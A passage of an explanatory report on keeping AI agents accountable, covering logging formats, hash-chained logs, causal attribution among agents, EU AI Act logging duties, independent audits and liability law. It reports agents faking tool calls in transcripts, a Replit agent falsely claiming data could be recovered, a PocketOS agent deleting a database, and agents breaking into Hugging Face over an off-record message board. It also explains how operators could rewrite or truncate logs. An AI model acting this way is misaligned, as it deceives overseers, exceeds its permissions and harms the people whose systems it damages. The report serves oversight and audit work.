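| With whose permission? | The access rights at the time, and any approval with the reviewer's name | Rights that someone set outside the conversation |
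| On what information? | The instructions, files and results the model received | Text the harness cut when it summarised a long task |
| With what effect? | The database's own log, and the record before and after | Anything a tool did beyond what it reported back |

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for recording what an agent did. Each session log identifies the harness and lists events in order, including prompts, tool calls and results. A signed statement links the sessions to the change they produced and identifies an accountable owner. The fields for the model and the parent session are optional, so a log could follow the format and still not show which model ran or who delegated the task. Kainan and Hershman both work for the software company JFrog and have not reported on the design in operation.

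Transcripts are weakest as a record of what an agent's actions caused. In the Canadian guide's example, the agent sent a reply and the ticketing system closed the request, so the transcript might show only the reply. Transcripts can also contain false entries. The independent review of the Hugging Face intrusion, cited by Kainan and Hershman, found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Those agents were working in unusual tests, so the rate probably doesn't apply to office work.

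The agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. The Replit agent, for example, made a false claim about data recovery. Only the database's records can show what an agent deleted.

### What makes an agent auditable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability means that someone can determine whether an agent followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing means examining that evidence. A company may therefore hire good independent auditors and still learn little if its agents left no evidence to examine.

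Nian and colleagues set five requirements for an auditable agent:

- **Actions:** the log records each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that says the agent queried a database, but not what it asked or received, is not enough.
- **Context:** the log covers the whole run, including blocked attempts, retries and approvals.
- **Rules:** the log contains the facts needed to check whether the agent complied.
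- **Responsibility:** an auditor can trace an action back through the agents and people who delegated it.
- **Integrity:** nobody can change the log without detection.

In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was evading the check. A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If deletions need approval but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied, no matter how many entries the log contains.

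Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most of the findings involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The scan did not measure record-keeping, though projects with such weaknesses may well keep poor records too.

A gateway that screens an agent's tool calls and writes a signed record of each one added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That is less than 1% of even a one-second model response, so speed is a poor reason not to keep records. The gateway blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

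The third set concerned missing logs. The researchers hid statistical signals in each agent's writing, which let them attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent in teams of four to six. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, that figure fell to between 22% and 24%. This technique might help when agents have written a report together, but it cannot recover a deleted database entry. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a working system.

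### How a hash chain exposes changes

The usual way to protect a log is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that works like a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

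| i | Entry | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened the customer's two records | 4f2 |
| 2 | Agent deleted the older record | 9a7 |
| 3 | Agent reported that the address was correct | c31 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Agent read the older record". The entry's hash is now 1d8, which doesn't match the stored 9a7. If the person replaces 9a7 with 1d8, entry 3 no longer matches, because c31 was calculated from 9a7.

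But whoever controls the whole log can recalculate that hash too, perhaps getting 6e0. All three entries then match, and an investigator who has only the log will find nothing wrong. If the company had already given c31 to an outsider, the investigator could compare it with 6e0 and see that someone had rewritten the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, suggests saving the latest hash in a public log or in storage that nobody can overwrite.

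Cutting entries off the end of the log is even easier than rewriting them. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the outsider should hold the number of entries as well as the latest hash. The longer the company waits between lodging these, the more time the operator has to alter new entries. If the company lodges them every hour on the hour and an agent deletes a record at 9.10, the operator has 50 minutes to rewrite the log entry for that deletion.

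An operator that holds the key for a log's digital signatures can still rewrite the log and sign the new version. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that outsiders must still trust the operator if a protected log is kept entirely within the operator's own systems.

### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the events written into it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that guarantees the integrity of recorded events, but says explicitly that the system does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

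*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain's failure is expected, since a hash chain only detects changes made after an entry is recorded.

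The outside log could come from a gateway or from the system the agent acted on. If the database shows a deletion and the harness log has no matching request, the harness log is incomplete. Having both outside logs is better, because an agent may bypass the gateway. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to Railway, so Railway was in the best position to record it.

### Finding the cause among several agents

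*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a task, there may be no single log that contains the whole decision. An investigator who has every log still has to work out whose actions mattered. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose doing this by asking what would have happened without a given command.

In Audita, each agent signs its commands, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. The operator, vendors, insurer and regulator each hold a copy of the record's hashes, which reveal any later changes to it. After an accident, Audita first sets aside commands that did not affect the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the harm, and checks this by re-running events without them.

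Suppose two agents each order a warehouse robot into an aisle where someone is working, and either order would have been enough. Removing one order changes nothing, so a test that removed commands one at a time would clear both agents. Audita removes both and finds that the accident no longer happens. It calculates each agent's degree of responsibility as

ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of commands in the set and |W| is the number of other events the test has to hold fixed. Here ρ = 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. These degrees are not shares of blame and need not add up to one. If one agent had passed the order to another and the accident needed both messages, removing either would have prevented it, so each agent would score 1.

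Audita can also treat a missing command, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, as a cause of an accident. It reports separately whether each agent breached a duty, so an agent can be a cause of the accident without being at fault.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language-model agents solving school maths problems with deliberately introduced faults. Audita's error, the gap between the reported and true degrees of responsibility, was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model judging from the log and 0.223 for the best existing method. The comparison favours Audita somewhat, because the "true" answers use its own definition of responsibility. Under that definition, 138 of 145 failures had more than one responsible agent, but the language-model judge could name only one.

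In the main simulated robot accidents, Audita assigned responsibility exactly as it had been set up in the simulation. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, it assigned no blame, while language-model judges named someone every time, although they could answer "none". Another test used two accidents with identical command records. In one, both commands took effect, while in the other a lockout stopped the second command. Methods that read only the transcript gave the same answer for both accidents, so they were wrong about one.

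Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, at least two of which would often fail in practice:

- **Investigators can re-run the system exactly.** This is seldom possible with commercial models that run on the developer's computers, and Audita can then give only a statistical estimate. On 184 existing logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than the language-model judges.
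- **Agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.** The agents that entered Hugging Face used an improvised message board. When Du and Chen moved 31% of coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although no innocent agent took the blame.
- **Nobody steals a signing key.** Otherwise a thief could issue commands in another agent's name.

The calculation also takes twice as long with each candidate command added. It takes about a second for eight, which implies over an hour for 20 and about seven weeks for 30. An incident with hundreds of agents would need a much narrower question or an approximate method.

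Even an exact re-run can mislead an investigator about which steps affected the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example in which one step retrieves information, a later step acts on it, and each contributes half of the outcome. In one run in ten, the later step does the opposite of what the information indicates. In those runs, changing the information moves the two halves in opposite directions, so the outcome stays the same and the retrieval appears to have had no effect. To recognise such a case, an investigator would need a record of the run's random choices, which most logs lack.

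The evidence for Audita comes entirely from simulations and test problems, so for now Audita is better suited to guiding an investigation than to settling one.

### The EU's duties to record events and keep logs

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. Some agents used in hiring, credit or public benefits may count as high-risk, but a coding agent like the one at PocketOS probably would not.

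The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Mahale points out that the act sets no minimum for other high-risk systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the act requires traceability but not a particular design. A provider could therefore probably comply without a hash chain or a field for approvals.

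*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a minimal log might satisfy part of the recording duty but still contain too little information to support the human oversight the act also requires. A European standard on logging may eventually supply the details. Its draft was in public enquiry until 20 August 2026.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Providers have a similar duty. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare breach, which came to light after 12 weeks, but far too short for a dispute like Robodebt, where the government questioned earnings from years earlier. Providers must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so investigators may still have a description of how an agent was supposed to work long after its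 logs have been deleted.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the Omnibus's publication date as 24 July, nine days before the duties were due to start.

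| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software that assesses credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and change little afterwards.

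The right to an explanation took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. It lets people adversely affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Mahale points out that this right will exist for 16 months without the logging duty that could support it. A lender might have to explain why it refused a loan even though the act had not required anyone to record what the lender's agent did.

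### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A log detailed enough for an investigator can contain medical information, passwords and confidential business methods, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Passwords and other credentials are easy to leave out, because an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not the secret itself. Personal information is harder to leave out, because the investigator may need to see what the agent read.

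*aiAuthZ* describes a log design that encrypts each entry's contents and makes them unreadable when the retention period ends. The hashes remain, so an auditor can still verify the chain and see what the system decided. This would let a company erase personal data without breaking the log, but someone can sometimes work out the original data from its hash. For example, an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the contents, would prevent this.

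To protect trade secrets, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes keeping the records private and storing only their hashes outside the organization. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds a way to disclose individual events, so a company could show an investigator one deletion without opening the whole log. But the company might choose only the events that suit it, so someone independent should decide which ones to examine. A court can do this in a lawsuit, and Mondaq reports that Italian courts can now order the disclosure of system logs while protecting trade secrets.

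Nian and colleagues also suggest recording less, but acknowledge that they have not shown which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit. It is probably safest to record less about routine reading of public material, but approvals, payments, deletions and disclosures need full records.

Storing logs need not cost much. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each log entry takes up 50 kilobytes, six months of logs come to about 1.8 gigabytes. Logs for 500 such agents would take up less than a terabyte, although keeping a copy of every document they read could multiply that many times. Searching the logs can cost far more, as OpenAI found with its old runs. Recording the account, the system and the type of action in consistent fields would make some searches much cheaper, because a database query could then find every deletion without a model reading each transcript.

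## Independent audits

Customers and citizens rarely see an agent's logs, so they depend on an independent auditor to examine them. How much the auditor's approval is worth depends on what the auditor examined, who paid for the audit and what the company held back.

### Four exercises called an audit

| Exercise | Who usually pays | Usual access | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of an agent's behaviour | Developer or deployer, though some non-profits charge nothing | Use of the agent, sometimes its written reasoning | The agent behaved acceptably on those tasks, in that version and harness |
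| Check of a deployer's controls | Deployer | Policies, settings, staff and a sample of logs | The controls existed and worked in the cases examined |
| Review of a developer's safety practices | Developer, or a non-profit's donors | Internal documents, test results and staff | The evidence supports what the developer says about risk |
| Investigation after an incident | The company involved, or a government | Records of the event, staff, sometimes the model | There is no pass, only findings about what happened and why |

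A good result in one exercise is weak evidence about the others. The electricity company's agent could behave perfectly in a test while holding a credential that lets it delete the whole customer table. A check of the company's controls should find the credential, but it would not show how often the agent tries to delete data.

METR has objected to loose use of the word "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its tests of early versions of GPT-4 and Claude should not count as audits. The tests were informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

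An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this by taking no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But even an unpaid auditor needs the developer's permission to test a model that only the developer can run. That page lists 15 model evaluations, and METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which outsiders can download and run.

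### What a sample can show

Auditors can seldom check everything an agent does, so they examine a sample. Suppose a reviewer looks at n cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For samples of more than about 50, this is close to 3/n.

| Cases reviewed, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 cases at that rate |
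|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Utah is using such reviews to decide how much freedom to give an AI system. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, a system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

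If the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it. If all 500 cases are clean, the highest plausible error rate falls to 0.6%. A single error would raise it to about 0.9%. So the pilot also needs a rule, set in advance, for when an error brings back the stricter stage.

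The weekly sample gives weaker evidence about any one week. If it contained 50 cases, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about 6%. Ten weekly samples without errors would lower that limit back to 0.6%, provided the system had not changed.

The calculation assumes that the reviewed cases resemble future ones. The first patients may have simpler skin problems than later ones, and an update to the model or harness can make the old sample irrelevant. It also assumes that errors occur independently and that the reviewer notices all of them. A physician who catches half the errors and finds none in 500 cases has shown only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%.

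A random sample of 500 tasks will usually miss rare errors. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, the sample has a 95% chance of containing no example. At 1,000 tasks a day, the disaster would still happen about every ten days. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for runs in which agents had broken into real systems, and found seven. A random sample of 500 transcripts would have had roughly a one in 137,000 chance of including any of them.

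The bound also counts every error equally, whether the agent recommends a slightly unsuitable cream or mistakes a skin cancer for acne. Serious failures often depend on unusual conditions that a sample of short, ordinary tasks would not include, such as the missing rules in the Tencent experiment.

Auditors can do better by reviewing every deletion, large payment and disclosure, and by testing agents in conditions where they are likely to fail. Utah's pilot also limits possible damage directly, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

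### Certificates for agents

Companies that want to reassure customers can have their controls certified. The three schemes below examine quite different things.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI: responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews | A certification firm that the organisation pays |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on a particular agent, with regular tests of its behaviour | An outside auditor that the agent's supplier pays |
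| CAGE-1 | Whether an agent's controls stop an invalid action before it takes effect | The proposal is for companies to use themselves |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, so an auditor can award the certificate without running the agent. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a buyer needs to check that it includes the agent it is buying. At PocketOS, a reviewer might have accepted a written access policy and a named person responsible for it without testing the token that was used to delete the database.

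The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents, in 2025. The standard's repeated tests make an auditor more likely to notice when an update changes an agent's behaviour. The company also arranges insurance for agents, so it profits if the standard spreads but has a reason to care whether certified agents cause losses.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes scoring agents on 12 subjects, including authority, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. Each subject gets one of five maturity levels, starting at zero for behaviour that nobody controls. Assessors use scenarios such as missing approvals, out-of-date information and conflicting policies. For example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, and the assessor checks that the instruction is not sent until the right person approves it. The assessor then repeats the request with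 the approval in place.

Sure argues that logs and review records show what happened but don't prove that a control would have stopped an invalid action. The scenarios address that gap better than a document review would. Under the scoring, a useful agent can also be unfit for release because of one badly controlled, high-risk subject, which an average score would hide.

No published study appears to show that certified agents cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones. A simple comparison wouldn't settle the question, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification. Researchers would need incident counts per task for certified and uncertified agents doing similar work, and few companies publish these figures. A certificate is evidence that an auditor looked at certain controls, and its value depends largely on whether the auditor tested them.

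### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Employers can use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the software, but the employer or vendor can pay for the audit.

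The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software puts forward 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can complete the audit, publish a poor result and keep using the software.

Employers also largely decide whether the law covers them, because it applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer whose software falls outside the definition does not have to publish either.

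The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the state auditors tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls did not reach the right place. The auditors also found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the department had found one case of non-compliance.

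Few candidates know that software rejected them, let alone whether anyone audited it, so the small number of complaints is unsurprising. An audit law for agents would need a public register of who must comply and an authority that checks the register without waiting for a complaint.

### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much outsiders can learn when a company lets them in. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They did more than repeat OpenAI's account, and their view of the agents' motive differed somewhat from the company's.

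Wijk and colleagues worked at first with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, which limited what they could see. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

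OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its planned fixes, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A business deciding whether to use OpenAI's agents would probably want to know about all three. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but OpenAI chose those advisers too.

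The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They could read what it had done, but could not test whether it would do the same with one condition changed, as Anthropic had tested its own models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

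There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving out a lot of data, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of their own behaviour. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it. A model from another developer would have been a useful check.

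OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. The investigators say that, apart from what they noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings, but the admission shows that an auditor can feel pressure even without taking a fee. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and does not depend on companies to invite it back.

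### METR's assessments of Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) also criticised a risk report by Anthropic, which had given it access. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

A later case shows what private access can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic called a factor above two plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR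 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a conclusion no one could have reached from the public version alone.

METR published that review on 5 November with a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. For about 11 weeks, METR had received internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR's best estimate was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

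Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might reach a different estimate from the same data.

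Audit reports do not always disclose redactions this fully. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR let participating companies withdraw at any point and remove any non-public information about themselves. It mentioned removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note. Companies might not have taken part without these terms, but the terms also allow a company to withdraw if it expects an embarrassing finding.

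### Why companies withhold evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development would show rivals how to do the same and worsen the risks METR was studying. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors.

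OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report had contained more than 100.

These reasons are plausible, and an auditor who published every detail of how to train a model faster could do real harm. But the company decides which details to remove, and a redaction that protects a trade secret can also hide an embarrassing result. A regulator or second auditor bound to confidentiality could read the full version and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The public would still have to trust someone, but would no longer rely only on an auditor working on the company's terms.

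Anthropic has since accepted tighter limits on what it can remove. In October it gave six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk staff, including laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

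Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Unlike Anthropic, which has agreed to this access voluntarily, a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

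### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Enforcement should be easier than in New York City because there are only a few large frontier developers, so the state can easily find out which ones have not produced an audit. A developer also cannot withdraw to avoid an unwelcome assessment, as companies could with METR's risk report.

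Deciding what an auditor should count as a pass will be harder. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, supports outside evaluation but wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can develop better standards.

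That objection applies most strongly to a general verdict that a developer is safe. Auditors can already check whether a developer ran the tests and kept the logs it promised, and whether it reported incidents on time. But if Illinois's auditors check only whether a developer follows its own safety rules, a developer with weak rules could pass more easily than one with strict rules. The auditors would need to report what the rules require as well as whether the developer followed them.

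An annual audit may also lag behind the models. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks and described a situation that was already changing, and a developer can release several models in a year. Requiring auditors to review major changes between the yearly audits would help. SB 315 applies to developers, so its audits would not normally cover the credentials a deployer gives an agent. Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)* recommends that public bodies address part of that gap when they buy agents, by requiring independent verification that a supposedly isolated environment is isolated. Anthropic and its testing partner had both mistakenly believed that their environment was isolated.

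## Who pays under existing law, contracts and insurance

Whoever suffers a loss caused by an AI agent bears it unless a contract or court makes someone else pay, or an insurer covers it. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an April 2026 analysis by the law firm Venable, said that courts had not definitively decided whether a company is liable for an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and no US court appears to have done so by early December. Lawyers therefore argue from older rules and from a few cases about chatbots, hiring software and shopping assistants.

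### Claims in contract and negligence

A contract claim depends on what the parties promised each other. If a software company promises that its booking system will work 99.9% of the time, a customer can claim for an outage that breaks that promise without showing that anyone was careless. But Hugging Face was an outsider and had no contract with OpenAI covering what OpenAI's test agents did to Hugging Face's systems.

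An agent can also commit its deployer to a contract. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. If the electricity company's agent orders 500 meters instead of 50, the company may have to pay for all of them. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), if the two sides had agreed on a security procedure and one of them skipped it, the other may be able to reverse the transaction if the procedure would have caught the mistake. Courts have hardly tested these provisions.

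Fraud is harder to fit into existing rules. UK banks generally have to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, unless the customer was grossly careless. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that if a fraudster deceives the customer's AI agent, the payment may still count as authorised, even though the customer made no judgement at the time. It is then unclear whose care the bank should assess.

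A claimant can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, causing a foreseeable kind of harm. Legal experts quoted in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* expect most lawsuits over break-ins by AI agents to rest on negligence, and foreseeability gets easier to prove as incidents accumulate. In the Hugging Face case, a claimant could point to the alert that OpenAI's staff received two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face's own security weaknesses contributed. A court is unlikely to hear either argument soon, because Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

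Purely financial losses are much harder to recover under negligence law. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away, because the businesses had suffered no personal injury or property damage. A car rental firm that lost bookings in the PocketOS deletion could face the same obstacle if it sued the cloud provider. It might argue that deleted data is damaged property, a point on which courts have disagreed.

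### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. The agent's acts can bind the principal in three situations.

Actual authority is what the principal has given the agent, in words or by implication. A clerk whose employer tells her to buy meters also has implied authority to agree an ordinary delivery date. Apparent authority comes from the principal's behaviour towards outsiders. If the company makes the clerk its purchasing manager but privately limits her to orders under $5,000, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can usually enforce a $20,000 order. A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards while knowing the important facts, for example by keeping and installing the extra meters.

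*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) takes the elements of a legal agency relationship from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law. The principal must agree to the arrangement, the agent must agree or perform the service, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software has no legal capacity to agree. It owns nothing, owes no duty of loyalty that a court could enforce, and cannot be a defendant. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

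An AI agent's lack of legal personhood matters most when the agent exceeds its authority. If a human agent does so and the principal is not bound, an outsider who dealt with the agent can often sue that agent. Venable points out that with an AI agent there is no separate legal actor to take or share the blame, so if the deployer is not liable, the outsider may have nobody to sue.

Courts can still hold the deployer liable by treating the agent's messages as the company's own, or by finding that the company was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. They could also borrow the idea of apparent authority. If an electricity company puts an agent on its website to arrange payment plans, customers can reasonably believe it has the power to do so. The company might then be bound by an 18-month plan the agent agreed to, even if the agent had a hidden instruction to refuse plans longer than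 a year. A customer who persuades the agent to cancel a $10,000 bill in return for a poem would have a much weaker case.

Ratification requires knowledge, so a company that never reads its agents' logs could deny having accepted an unauthorised purchase. This gives companies a reason not to read the logs, although failing to read them might itself be negligent, which would reduce the advantage.

Regulators seem unlikely to accept an AI agent's independence as an excuse. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

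### Moffatt v. Air Canada and a Chinese case

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while looking for a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. According to a page linked from the same answer, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied within a week and was refused.

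In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim that many accounts mistakenly say the airline made itself. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

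Lawyers were still citing the decision in 2026, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The tribunal did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced.

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in the case of a chatbot that invented a university campus. According to Sixth Tone, the chatbot told a user named Liang that it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. The court held that the chatbot could not make a legally binding promise and that its developer had not authorised it to speak for the company. Song and Wang add that the court found the developer had taken reasonable care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and warning users about mistakes. They date the judgment to December 2025, while Gowling WLG dates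 it to January 2026 and reports that neither side appealed.

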